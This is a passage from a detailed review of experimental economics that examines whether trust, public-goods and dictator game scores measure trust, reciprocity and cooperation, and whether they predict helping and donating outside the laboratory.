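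In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found the same general pattern in small samples from Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, contrasted the fear of betrayal with a possible opposing motive, that people trust strangers as a matter of principle. Someone who trusts on principle might send money while expecting little back, and someone who hates betrayal might send nothing while thinking well of most people, so the amount sent would reveal little about what either of them expected.

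### What goes into the amount returned

Unlike the sender, the receiver moves last, so she takes no risk and does not have to guess what anybody else will do. If she returns money in a one-shot, anonymous game, she must have some motive other than profit. Researchers usually take that motive to be reciprocity, which Cox defines as a motivation to repay a generous or helpful action with another. But she might also return money because she is generous to everyone, or because she now has much more than the sender.

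The last motive alone can produce a high score. Suppose both players started with 10 dollars and the sender passed on 5. The sender now has 5 dollars and the receiver has 25. If the receiver wants equal payoffs, she returns 10 of the 15 dollars she received. More generally, after a transfer of s dollars, equality requires a return r$ that satisfies

10 + 3s − r$ = 10 − s + r$,

so r$ is 2s and the return ratio is always two thirds. If the receiver started with nothing, as in some versions of the game, equality requires her to return 2s − 5 dollars (or nothing, if that is negative). She would then return 5 of 15 dollars after a transfer of 5, and 15 of 30 after a transfer of 10, for ratios of 0.33 and 0.50. The same wish for equality makes her look twice as trustworthy in one version as in the other after a transfer of 5 dollars.

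Cox's second control separates reciprocity from these other motives. Thirty-two receivers started with the amounts that receivers in the trust game had held after the transfer, and their partners started with what the senders had kept. A receiver might start with 25 dollars and her partner with 5, for example. The partners had made no choice, and nobody knew that the amounts came from other people's decisions, so the receivers had no favor to repay.

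| | Trust game | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent | $5.97 | $3.63 | $2.34 |
| Average amount returned | $4.94 | $2.06 | $2.88 |

In this control, 13 of the 32 receivers gave their partner something, and the average amount given was about 40 percent of the average returned in the trust game. The sender's choice seemed to matter most after larger transfers. When the sender had sent all 10 dollars, five of 13 receivers returned at least 10 dollars, compared with one of 13 in the control.

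The evidence for reciprocity is weaker than the evidence for trust. The difference in average returns was significant on one test (p = 0.018), borderline on a second (p = 0.061) and not significant on a third (p = 0.219), although a regression that controlled for the amount sent supported reciprocity. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the experiment online with people in the United States. Senders again sent less when receivers could not return anything. But receivers who got the money automatically did not return significantly less than receivers whose partner had chosen to send it.

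An earlier extension by Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015), in *Trust and reciprocity*, did find reciprocity after accounting for the inequality that the transfer had created. The adjustment is sensible because a larger transfer is both a bigger favor and a bigger reason to reduce the inequality. Still, the failed replication makes it risky to assume that a return ratio mostly measures a response to being trusted. Much of the ratio, and in some groups perhaps nearly all of it, may reflect the same sharing that appears in a dictator game.

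### Survey answers and the two scores

If the amount sent measures trust, people who say they trust others should send more. *Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) tested this with Harvard undergraduates. The students first answered a long questionnaire. One question, used in American surveys for decades, was whether most people can be trusted or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". Three to four weeks later, 196 of the students played a trust game. Partners met before playing, the sender could pass on up to 15 dollars, and the experimenter doubled the amount sent.

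None of ten general questions about trust correlated significantly with the amount sent. An index of such questions had a correlation of 0.34 with the amount respondents returned when they played as receiver. This correlation is modest, accounting for about 12 percent of the variation in returns, but it suggests that the questions measure a person's trustworthiness better than their trust.

Questions about past conduct predicted sending better. Glaeser and colleagues asked students how often they lent money or belongings to friends and left their door unlocked. An index of the answers correlated with the amount sent at 0.22. The amount sent therefore seems to partly reflect something that lasts beyond the session, although this explains only a small part of the variation in amounts sent.

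One explanation for the odd result is that people judge others by themselves. A student who would return the money may assume that most people would, and say so in a survey, even if she dislikes risk too much to send any. In *Understanding Trust*, Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales (2013) make the related argument that the amount sent reflects both beliefs about other people and preferences such as attitudes to risk, while the survey question mostly captures the beliefs. On this account, the survey and the game can disagree without either being a bad measure.

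The Harvard result may also be specific to its setting. Ernst Fehr and colleagues found the opposite in a large sample of German households in 2003, where survey measures of trust were related to sending but not to returning. Glaeser and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to rule out a weak link between the survey questions and sending. Because the Harvard partners had met, a sender's impression of her partner may also have mattered more than her opinion of people in general. In *The Preference Survey Module*, Kosfeld and Sharafi (2023) found mixed results when they tested whether survey questions predict game behavior among students in Tehran.

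To make the sending score measure belief, a researcher could ask senders how much they expect back, and measure their generosity and attitude to risk separately. The return ratio doesn't need correcting for beliefs or risk, but it depends on the partner, so the same receiver may look trustworthy with one sender and not with another. At Harvard, receivers returned less to a partner of another race or nationality, and 11 of the 12 receivers who were sent money and returned none had a sender of a different race. Senders with better-educated parents or more friends got more back.

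### Trustworthiness outside the game

When people call an electrician trustworthy, they mean partly that her wiring will not catch fire. The trust game does not measure this kind of competence, because returning 15 of 30 dollars takes no skill. Yan and colleagues describe trust in people as a matter of benevolence, integrity and intentions, and trust in AI systems as mainly a matter of ability and reliability. A return ratio may bear on the qualities that matter for trust in people, but it has almost no connection with ability or reliability.

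The game also gives the receiver little opportunity to be dishonest. Both players know the multiplier and the amount sent, so she has nothing to conceal. A car mechanic, by contrast, knows whether the brakes need replacing, and the customer has to rely on his word. Someone could return half of the money in every trust game and still lie to a customer about the brakes.

In the standard game, the receiver has not promised anything either. If she keeps all the money, she disappoints the sender but breaks no agreement, and she may regard the transfer as a gamble the sender chose to take. Someone with that attitude could always keep her word and still score zero. Glaeser and colleagues brought the game closer to ordinary dealings by allowing half of the receivers, chosen at random, to promise to return at least as much as the sender sent. Because the money sent was doubled, keeping this promise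 meant returning at least half of the money received, a ratio of 0.5. Two receivers who return 0.4 get the same score, even if one has broken this promise and the other promised nothing and has only been less generous than she could have been.

The receiver also decides only once, with at most 30 dollars of transferred money at stake in the usual version, and she knows exactly how much each possible return will cost her. A borrower has to keep paying for months or years, perhaps after losing a job, and cannot know when she takes out the loan how hard it will be to repay. Field studies are needed to test whether people who return more in the game are also more likely to repay a loan.

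## The public-goods game: separating cooperation from confusion and strategy

Players in a public-goods game all choose at once, so each has to guess what several others will do, whereas the receiver in a trust game already knows what her partner has done. The rules are also harder to follow than those of the dictator and trust games. A contribution may therefore come from concern for the group, optimism about what the others will give, an attempt to influence their later choices, or a misunderstanding of the payoffs.

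Being generous costs little in this game. In Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's version, which has four players and a marginal return of 0.5, each pound contributed costs the giver 50 pence and earns the other three players £1.50 in total. The giver therefore pays 33 pence for every pound the others receive, the same price as in Cox's control for the trust game and a third of the price in an ordinary dictator game.

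### What players contribute

*Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) is a meta-analysis of 27 studies covering 711 groups of players. On average, players contributed about 38 percent of their endowment. They contributed more when the marginal return was higher, when they could talk to each other, when groups kept the same members, when the instructions described contributing in positive terms, and when the players were children. They contributed less when they had played the game before, when their endowments were unequal, and when the experimenter first asked what they expected the others to do.

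These results give some support to every account of why people contribute. A higher marginal return makes generosity cheaper, so generous people should contribute more. Players who stay together can influence each other, which gives even selfish players a reason to contribute. Experienced players should make fewer mistakes.

The effect of the marginal return may not extend to games that people play only once. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) reports that higher returns did not significantly raise contributions in such games. This is some evidence against the idea that contributors weigh the benefit to others against the cost to themselves.

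When people play repeatedly, they typically contribute about half of their endowment in the first round and less in later rounds. Bin Tareaf (2026) compared language models with this pattern in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* and found that none of the models tested matched people's final contributions.

### Contributing as an investment

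A selfish player may contribute in the early rounds if she expects the others to follow her example. Suppose that the marginal return is 0.4 and that each of her three partners always contributes the average of what their groupmates contributed in the previous round. If she contributes one extra token now, she gets 0.4 back and loses 0.6. In the next round, each partner contributes a third of a token more, which brings her another 0.4. In the round after that, each partner contributes two ninths of a token more because the other two partners had raised their contributions. That brings her about 0.27, which gives her an overall profit.

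One would expect a shrewd selfish player with cooperative partners to contribute in early rounds but nothing in the last, when she has nobody left to influence.

Researchers can remove this strategic motive by having people play only once or by forming new groups after every round. If strategy explained most contributions, people should contribute much less in changing groups than in fixed ones. But Houser and Kurzban, in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, note that reshuffling players has lowered contributions in some experiments, raised them in others and made no difference in the rest. Zelmer's analysis found that contributions were higher in fixed groups on average. Strategy probably explains some contributions, but it can't explain the ones people make in one-shot games.

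### What a player would do in every case

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) studied how a player's contribution depends on what the others give, without the complications of repeated play. They used the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in each possible situation.

Forty-four students at the University of Zurich played once in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and the marginal return was 0.4. They first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a 21-row table with what they would contribute for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. In each group, a die roll picked one member whose contribution was taken from the table, while the other three members' ordinary contributions counted.

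Suppose the other three players contributed 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth had written 5 in the row for that average. The fund then contained 23 tokens, each player received 9.2 from it, and the fourth ended with 24.2. She would have earned more by writing zero in that row, and the same was true of every other row, so a selfish player who understood the game would have filled the table with zeros.

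Fischbacher and colleagues classified 13 of the 44 students as free riders because they contributed nothing, however much the others gave. Half of the 44 were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when others contributed more. Six had a hump-shaped pattern, in which their contributions rose until the others gave about half of their tokens and then fell. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) found similar proportions among 140 students.

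| Type of player | 44 students (2001) | 140 students (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 50% | 55% |
| Free rider | 30% | 23% |
| Hump-shaped | 14% | 12% |
| Other | 7% | 10% |

Most conditional cooperators were less generous than the groups they imagined. Only four of the 22 in the first experiment matched the others' average contribution exactly in every row of their tables, and only 12 percent of the conditional cooperators' entries were above that average.

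Simple altruism doesn't explain these tables. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that if people care about others' welfare or enjoy giving, as some theories assume, a player should contribute the same amount whatever the others do. Each token costs the giver 0.6 and brings the other three a total of 1.2, however much they contribute.

A dislike of unequal outcomes predicts conditional cooperation. Suppose the other three players each contribute 10 tokens and Ana contributes fewer. Every token she holds back puts her one token further ahead of each of them. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, which averages the penalty for being ahead over the other players, contributing another token loses her 0.6 tokens and reduces the penalty by β. She therefore contributes exactly 10 if β is above 0.6 and nothing if it is below. The model has the same problem here as in the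 dictator game, because it predicts exact matching or nothing, while most conditional cooperators contribute something in between. A rule such as "do roughly your share" would fit about as well.

The tables also show why a single contribution is a poor measure of character. Suppose Ana and Ben would both contribute half of whatever the others give. Ana expects the others to give 16 tokens, so she contributes 8 and scores 0.4. Ben expects them to give 4, so he contributes 2 and scores 0.1. Ana's score is four times Ben's only because she expects the others to give more, even though the two are equally willing to cooperate.

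### Why contributions fall

Fischbacher and Gächter combined the tables with a repeated game to find out why contributions decline. Their 140 students filled in the table and also played ten rounds in groups that changed every round. Half of the sessions began with the table and half with the rounds. In each round, the students guessed how much the others would contribute and earned a little extra for accuracy. Fischbacher and Gächter could predict what a student would contribute by looking up her guess in her table.

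Contributions fell in all six sessions and were almost always lower than students expected from others. Students adjusted their expectations only part of the way toward what they had just seen. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that contributions decline mainly because most people want to give somewhat less than others do, and that contributions would fall even in a group without free riders.

Suppose four players each contribute 80 percent of what they expect the others to contribute on average. In the first round they expect 10 tokens, so they contribute 8. They then lower their expectation to 9, halfway between what they expected and what they saw, and contribute 7.2. If they continue this way, they contribute about 3 tokens in the tenth round. Their scores fall from 0.4 to about 0.15, although none of them has become less cooperative in character.

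The tables did not predict contributions perfectly. Students' expectations affected what they gave in the ten rounds even after Fischbacher and Gächter took the tables into account, so the tables understated how strongly people respond to others. In the 2001 experiment, the 13 students who wrote zero in every row still contributed an average of 2 tokens in their ordinary decisions, although a selfish player had little reason to contribute anything in a game played once.

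### Paying to punish

In the standard game, conditional cooperators who are tired of free riders can respond only by contributing less, which also hurts the other cooperators. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Fehr and Gächter let players see what the others had contributed after each round and pay to reduce a particular player's earnings. Contributions rose substantially, even in groups that changed every round.

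In a common version, each token a player spends on punishment takes three from the target. Suppose three players contribute all 20 tokens, the fourth contributes nothing and the marginal return is 0.4. The free rider has 44 tokens and the others have 24 each. If each of the three spends 2 tokens on punishment, the free rider loses 18 and ends with 26, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing everything. The threat of this punishment would make contributing profitable for him even if he cared only about his own earnings.

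But a selfish player has no reason to carry out a threat to punish a free rider she won't meet again. In a 2002 experiment, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter changed the groups so that no two players met twice. About 84 percent of the players still punished somebody at least once, and in about three quarters of the punishments, a player who had contributed more than average punished one who had contributed less than average. Chaudhuri's survey of the field reports that conditional cooperators can often sustain high contributions by punishing free riders.

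Punishment works much better in some places than in others. In a 2008 study by Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter, students in 16 cities played the same game with punishment. The average contribution ranged from 5.7 of 20 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. In some cities, players often punished people who contributed more than they did, which discouraged high contributions.

The score means something different once players can punish each other. Someone who contributes 18 tokens in Boston may be cooperative, or may just expect to lose money by contributing less, like the ultimatum proposer who offers half because she fears rejection. The decision to punish is better evidence of a social preference, because punishing costs money and brings the punisher no later benefit when the groups change. But it isn't necessarily evidence of kindness, since some students were punished for being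 generous.

### Contributing to a computer

So far the argument has assumed that players understand the game. A selfish player's best contribution is zero, and nobody can contribute less than that. Harbaugh and Krause (2000) point out in *Children's Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments* that any mistake by a selfish player therefore looks like altruism. A selfish player who picks a number between 0 and 20 at random will contribute 10 tokens on average, the same as someone who deliberately gives half.

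In 1995, James Andreoni tried to measure how much people contribute out of confusion. Houser and Kurzban report that he compared an ordinary five-player game with one that paid players by rank. The player who contributed least in a round received 95 cents, the next received 87 cents, and so on. The total was fixed, so the group couldn't gain from cooperating, and Andreoni attributed any contributions in the ranked game to confusion. He concluded that confusion and kindness were about equally important causes of cooperation. But contributing still moved other players up the ranking, so an altruist could have contributed to help them, and the unusual payment rule may itself have confused some players.

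Houser and Kurzban used a simpler test, replacing the other players with computers. Twenty students at the University of Arizona played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with 50 tokens per round and a marginal return of 0.5. Another 32 students each played the same game with three computer players. Before every round, these students learned how much the computers would contribute and that their own choice would not affect that amount. Their contributions could benefit nobody except perhaps the experimenter, who would have to pay them less.

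| Share of tokens contributed | With people | With computers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 62% | 46% | 16 points |
| Last round | 51% | 14% | 37 points |
| All ten rounds | 52.8% | 28.6% | 24.2 points |

If students were equally confused in both games, as Houser and Kurzban assume, confusion accounts for 28.6 of the 52.8 percentage points, or about 54 percent of all contributions. Because contributions fell faster in the game with computers, Houser and Kurzban also conclude that the decline in the ordinary game came entirely from students learning how the payoffs worked.

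The conclusion about the decline is less convincing than the one about the average. If the subtraction is correct in every round, contributions that depend on people being present rose from 16 to 37 points over ten rounds, while total contributions fell. It seems more likely that students learned faster with computers, since they knew what the computers would do and could see the effect of their own choices more clearly. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that this difference could make them underestimate confusion in the ordinary game. Contributions in their five human groups were also unusually high and fell by only about 20 percent, compared with about 50 percent in Andreoni's experiment.

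Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West took the idea further in 2013 with a version in which people did not know they were playing with others. Players put money into a "black box" that they were told returned an amount according to a formula, but their payoffs depended on other participants, as in an ordinary public-goods game. People contributed similar amounts in the black-box and ordinary games. In a popular account on PsyPost, the researchers explain that players in all three versions tended to repeat what had raised their earnings and reverse what had lowered them.

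Learning of this kind is slow because the other players' choices obscure the effect of one's own. With a marginal return of 0.4, a player who contributes 10 more tokens than in the previous round loses 6. If the others happen to contribute 20 more tokens, she gains 8, so her earnings rise by 2 and she may conclude that contributing pays. Burton-Chellew and West found that learning from one's own earnings also best explains how fast contributions fell in 237 published games (*Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*).

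In 2016, Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and West made the most direct challenge to Fischbacher and colleagues by having people fill in the table for games with computers. They found the same pattern of conditional cooperation as in games with people. A computer gets no benefit from a contribution and can't be treated unfairly, so a player has no obvious reason to match what it gives. Some players may have thought that contributing pays better when others contribute too.

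*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) separated the two explanations of the decline by separately controlling whether players could see their own earnings and whether they could see their groupmates' contributions. Contributions fell most when players could see their earnings, whether or not they could also see what the others gave. More than half of the players said they were trying to make as much money as possible for themselves. That answer is hard to reconcile with a large voluntary contribution by someone who understands the game, although people may describe their motives inaccurately.

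### Can better instructions remove the confusion?

Defenders of the game have some evidence that learning doesn't fully explain the decline in contributions. Fischbacher and Gächter cite a 1988 experiment in which Andreoni stopped a game and restarted it. Contributions recovered after the restart, although players who had learned that contributing loses money should still have known that. In the experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues, all 44 students correctly answered ten test questions about the payoffs before playing.

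*Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* (Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher, 2023) tested whether people become selfish when told which choice earns them the most. In the study, 93 students in Munich played in groups of three. About half read an extra paragraph that explained why a player always earns most by contributing nothing and noted that the group earns most when everyone contributes everything. Their ordinary contributions averaged 8.0 of 20 tokens, compared with 9.2 for the other students. About two thirds of them were conditional cooperators, compared with 60 percent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

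With so few students, Granulo and colleagues could reliably detect only a fall of about 3.8 tokens or more in this contribution. They would probably have noticed if half of the 9.2 tokens had come from ignorance that a paragraph could correct, but they could easily have missed an effect half as large. The paragraph also may not have taught the students much. Those who read it answered 81 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 75 percent for the others, and this difference was not significant either.

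In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave players more training, then compared how they played with people and with computers. Players contributed significantly more with people, and the proportions of player types also differed. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences, not confusion, are the main reason players contribute to human groups. They suggest that players who contributed with computers were mostly following a social norm.

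Wang and colleagues had asked players how much they should contribute to earn the most if the others had given 30 units, and no more than 4 percent got it wrong. But in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out that 74 percent of the players in the second experiment failed an older question, which asked whether a player's most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute (it does not). Someone who knows that zero is best when the others give 30 units could still believe that a different amount is best when the others give more. Strømland and colleagues add that some players may think their contribution can influence the others within the same round. They also cite a study of 2,042 people in which about 40 percent misunderstood the most profitable choice even after passing a quiz.

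Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they could not show that the training had reduced confusion. They also note that players still contributed substantial amounts to computers. In earlier work by Fosgaard and colleagues, measured confusion changed considerably when the instructions described the same game as taking from a common fund instead of giving to it. Different wordings can therefore change scores partly by changing how players misunderstand the game. Wang and colleagues replied, in *Reply to Strømland et al*, that researchers should minimize confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

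Confusion seems to explain some contributions, but probably not all of them. Even well-trained players may misunderstand something about the payoffs while also contributing more with people than with computers. People continue to contribute to computers even after extra training. But in Houser and Kurzban's experiment and the later ones by Wang and colleagues, people gave more when other people would benefit.

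### How much of a contribution is prosocial

Houser and Kurzban's result is a reasonable starting point for estimating how much of people's contributions reflects cooperation. Students contributed 52.8 percent of their tokens when playing with people, 24.2 percentage points more than when playing with computers, so a little less than half of what they contributed depended on the presence of people. Some of that difference could be strategic, because the human groups stayed together and players can influence other people but can't influence a computer. However, the gap was still there in the last round, when strategy no longer offered any reward. The estimate is too high if the computer game was easier to understand, and too low if some people contribute to computers out of a habit of doing their share. It is also rough, because it comes from 52 students at one university.

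Even a precise average of contributions to computers would not show how much of one player's contribution is prosocial. Ana might contribute 8 tokens because she understands the game and wants to match the others, while Ben contributes 8 because he thinks it will make him money. Subtracting the average from both contributions would give Ana and Ben the same score.

A researcher could tell the two apart by having each of them fill in the table twice in one-shot games, once for human partners and once for computers. Ben would probably write the same numbers both times. If Ana wrote 8 for human partners who give 10, but 1 for computers that give 10, the 7-token difference would be good evidence that she responds to people. It would not show that she is generous to everyone, because she might write zero for human partners who give nothing.

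## Whether people's scores agree with each other and predict conduct outside the laboratory

If a game score measures a lasting trait, it should agree with the person's behavior on another day, in another game and outside the laboratory. People's scores in different games agree moderately well with each other, but much less with their behavior outside the laboratory, such as how they respond when a charity collector stops them on the way home.

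Researchers usually express agreement as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means neither helps predict the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, which is a quarter when the correlation is 0.5.

### The same player on another day

The simplest test of reliability is to have the same people play the same game again. In a 2012 study, Stefan Volk, Christian Thöni and Winfried Ruigrok asked people three times over five months how much they would contribute to a public good, depending on what others gave. The group's overall pattern was stable, and individuals' answers were stable too, but less so.

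In 2017, Jeannette Brosig-Koch, Thomas Riechmann and Joachim Weimann repeated variants of the dictator game with the same people and found that generous choices became rarer over time. By the last session, most decisions were consistent with pure selfishness. Most of the people who stuck to their earlier choices had been selfish from the start.

A general fall in giving does not make a score unreliable in the statistical sense. If Ana's gift falls from 5 dollars to 3 and Ben's falls from 3 to 1, the correlation between the two sessions is perfect, because Ana is still 2 dollars ahead. But a score that ranks people correctly can still be a bad estimate of how generous each of them is. Ben's first gift, for example, was three times his second.

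The evidence is mixed on whether taking part in many experiments changes how people play. *Does Experience Affect Fairness, Reciprocity and Cooperation in Lab Experiments?* (Medda, Pelligra and Reggiani, 2016) reports a study at the University of Cologne that compared people who had taken part in at least 15 earlier experiments with people who had taken part in one to five. It found no significant difference in how the two groups played four games. But Matthey and Regner (2013) had reported that people who had often taken part in similar experiments were less generous, and Conte and colleagues (2014) had found that experienced players contributed less to public goods.

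Because Medda and colleagues compared different people, they could not tell whether anyone's giving had changed. Players who keep more money earn more from experiments, so they may be more likely to keep taking part.

### The same player in another game

In 2014 Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand analyzed thousands of decisions by more than 1,400 people and found that those who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others. The correlations were just as strong when the decisions were made an average of 124 days apart. Cooperative players also described themselves as more cooperative and did more in a task where helping took real effort. Peysakhovich and his colleagues called this general tendency the "cooperative phenotype".

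The four-month gap makes a passing mood an unlikely explanation for the consistency in people's play, but a misunderstanding could last that long. Someone who wrongly thinks that contributing to a public good will earn her money may still think so four months later, and may make a similar mistake in a prisoner's dilemma. The study therefore supports a lasting tendency in how people play, but it is weaker evidence about their motives. The tendency also doesn't cover everything that economists call a social preference, since people's willingness to pay to punish others for breaking a norm was unrelated to how much they cooperated.

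Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez had each participant play several games in one session, for stakes of around £10. The study included eight kinds of decision, though no participant made all eight. The researchers could compare 24 pairs of decisions, and 16 of these had a statistically significant correlation, meaning one large enough that chance alone would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. The table shows the correlations for the three main games. The amount returned is what players sent back after receiving £15, the tripled value of a £5 transfer.

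| | Dictator's gift | Amount returned | Public-goods contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount returned | 0.50 | | |
| Public-goods contribution | 0.36 | 0.34 | |
| Amount sent in the trust game | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The strongest correlation is between how much people give as dictators and how much they return in the trust game. This fits the evidence from Cox and from Drucker and colleagues that much of what receivers return is ordinary sharing. The amount people send correlates less with dictator giving, as expected if sending also depends on their attitudes to risk and their expectations about the receiver.

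Whether people accepted or rejected ultimatum offers was only weakly related to their other decisions. Those who accepted an offer of £5 tended to give slightly less elsewhere.

These correlations probably overstate the agreement between lasting traits. The participants made all the decisions in one sitting, so a generous mood or a careless reading of the instructions could have affected several decisions. Most of the decisions also involved choosing a number of pounds, and some people may simply have liked to pick the middle of the range.

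### How noise hides a relation

Even if a trait does affect conduct, unreliable measurements make the relation look weaker than it is. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

The true correlation is the one a researcher would find if she measured each person enough times for random day-to-day variation to average out. Reliability here is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same kind.

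Suppose that the true correlation between generosity in a game and generosity to charity collectors is 0.5. If the game has a reliability of 0.5 and a single encounter with a collector has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation is

0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5 × 0.447 ≈ 0.22.

The game then seems to account for about 5 percent of the variation in donations, although the underlying tendencies share 25 percent of their variation. Even if the true correlation were perfect, the measured correlation would be only 0.45.

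A single encounter may well be that unreliable. Ana could walk past a collector because she is late for a train, has no coins or dislikes the charity, and we could infer little from any of these reasons about how she treats people in general.

The formula assumes that random errors in one measurement are unrelated to those in the other. This is reasonable when someone plays a game on Tuesday and meets a charity collector on Thursday, but not when they play two games in the same hour, because their mood can affect both and raise the observed correlation instead of lowering it.

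### Levitt and List's doubts and Camerer's reply

A game might also fail to predict conduct for reasons other than noise. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez summarize six reasons that Steven Levitt and John List gave in 2007 to doubt that results from these games apply elsewhere. People in a laboratory know that an experimenter is watching, and their choices are seldom fully anonymous. The context affects what they do, and the experimenter cannot control all of it. The stakes differ from those in ordinary life, and the participants differ from the people who make most of the decisions that economists care about. The rules also limit the players' options and how long their choices have consequences.

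The dictator experiments with hidden choices, earned money and an option to take show that several of these worries are justified. But *Do People Behave in Experiments as in the Field?* (Benz and Meier, 2008) points out that a difference between the laboratory and the outside world can change how generous people are on average, which people are the generous ones, or both. If being watched makes everybody give 2 dollars more, the average gift is misleading but the ranking of the players is still correct. The ranking changes too if being watched affects only the players who worry about their reputation.

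In a 2011 reply to Levitt and List, Colin Camerer argued that most experiments are meant to test general theories, and that the laboratory is as legitimate a place to do this as any particular market or village. He wrote that most experimental economists agree that "realism, generalizability, or external validity are not especially important". He also argued that results usually carry over to a particular setting when researchers design the experiment to match it closely.

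Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez accept many of Camerer's arguments but reject his claim about consensus, noting that journal articles rarely present results in line with it.

Camerer's first argument is a good defence of experiments that test whether selfishness alone can explain gifts to strangers. It does not support calling Ana trustworthy based on her return ratio, because that is a claim about her behaviour outside the game.

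### Five requests outside a London laboratory

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested such claims with 363 people, mostly current and former students, at the London School of Economics in the summer of 2012. They had each participant come to the laboratory on three days in one week. On the first day, participants answered the 20-item questionnaire about past helpfulness. On the second, they played the games, and the experimenters paid them for one chosen at random.

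On the third day, the participants chose between consumer products, a task unrelated to the study. The experimenters then paid them £30 in notes and coins and let them out one at a time, about three minutes apart. Outside, each participant met a research assistant who made one of five requests: help carrying two bulky but light boxes to the basement, the loan of a phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research. The participants had no reason to connect the request with the games they had played earlier in the week.

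The next table shows how many people received each request, how many agreed, and how their responses correlated with four of their decisions in the games. Only about half of the people in each column played as senders in the trust game.

| | Boxes | Phone | Children's charity | Environmental charity | Laboratory fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 44 | 59 | 73 | 48 |
| Helped or gave | 88% | 70% | 58% | 33% | 50% |
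| Dictator's gift | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Amount sent | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Amount returned | 0.18 | 0.27 | −0.18 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Public-goods contribution | 0.14 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.08 |

Counting all eight decisions and an extra measure that combined the three collections, there were 48 correlations. Only one was significant at the 5 percent level, a correlation of 0.54 between sending money in the trust game and giving to the children's charity. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 48 tests, so Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez regard this one as probably spurious. They also see no obvious reason why trusting a stranger with money should predict donations to children better than giving money away does.

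The results are erratic. For example, people who gave more in the dictator game gave somewhat less to the children's charity and somewhat more to the environmental one, although the assistant asked for both donations in the same way and with the same kind of bucket.

The games did slightly better at predicting the questionnaire. Total scores on its 20 questions correlated at 0.20 with the dictator's gift, 0.20 with the amount returned after a £5 transfer, and 0.14 with the public-goods contribution. Each game decision accounts for 4 percent or less of the variation in what people said about their past behavior.

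The final article appeared in 2019. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, a summary of the published research, counts 40 correlations between the games and the five requests, which is the total without the combined column. One of the 40 was significant, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

### Could the study have found a relation?

With 44 to 73 people per request, the study could easily have missed a weak relation between any one decision and any one request. In a sample of 50, a correlation must be at least about 0.28 to be significant. About 25 senders met the assistant with the boxes, and in a sample that size the correlation must be at least about 0.40. If the expected correlation were 0.22, as with the charity collectors, a study of 50 people would detect it only about one time in three. A study would need about 160 people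 to detect it four times in five.

In addition, only six of the 50 people refused the box request, so a game had little variation to predict.

Together, the 40 results are hard to reconcile with an expected correlation of 0.22 in every case. If that were the expected correlation, roughly 11 of them should have been significant, and at 0.14 five or six should have been, but only one was. These counts are rough because the same people's decisions appear in several correlations, and there is little reason to expect any relation for decisions about accepting ultimatum offers. Without the two decisions of that kind, the other 30 correlations average about 0.08.

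The combined column is the best evidence on donations because it includes about 180 people. With that many, a true correlation of 0.22 would be statistically significant more than four times in five. The correlation with the combined donations was −0.06 for the dictator's gift, −0.02 for the public-goods contribution and 0.03 for the amount returned after a £5 transfer. Allowing for chance, the true correlation for the dictator's gift could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.20 to 0.09. Combining charities adds some noise, since people were more willing to give to some than to others, but a correlation of 0.22 with these donations still looks unlikely.

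Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez were therefore right that the games predicted these requests poorly, but the games may still measure something lasting. If the true correlation between the underlying tendencies were 0.2, with the same reliabilities as before, the observed correlation would be 0.09, which their study could not distinguish from zero.

### What other studies found

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's 2019 article also includes a meta-analysis of earlier research. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) report in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* that its average correlation between games and behavior outside the laboratory was 0.14, and that 39.7 percent of the correlations were significant. A correlation of 0.14 accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation.

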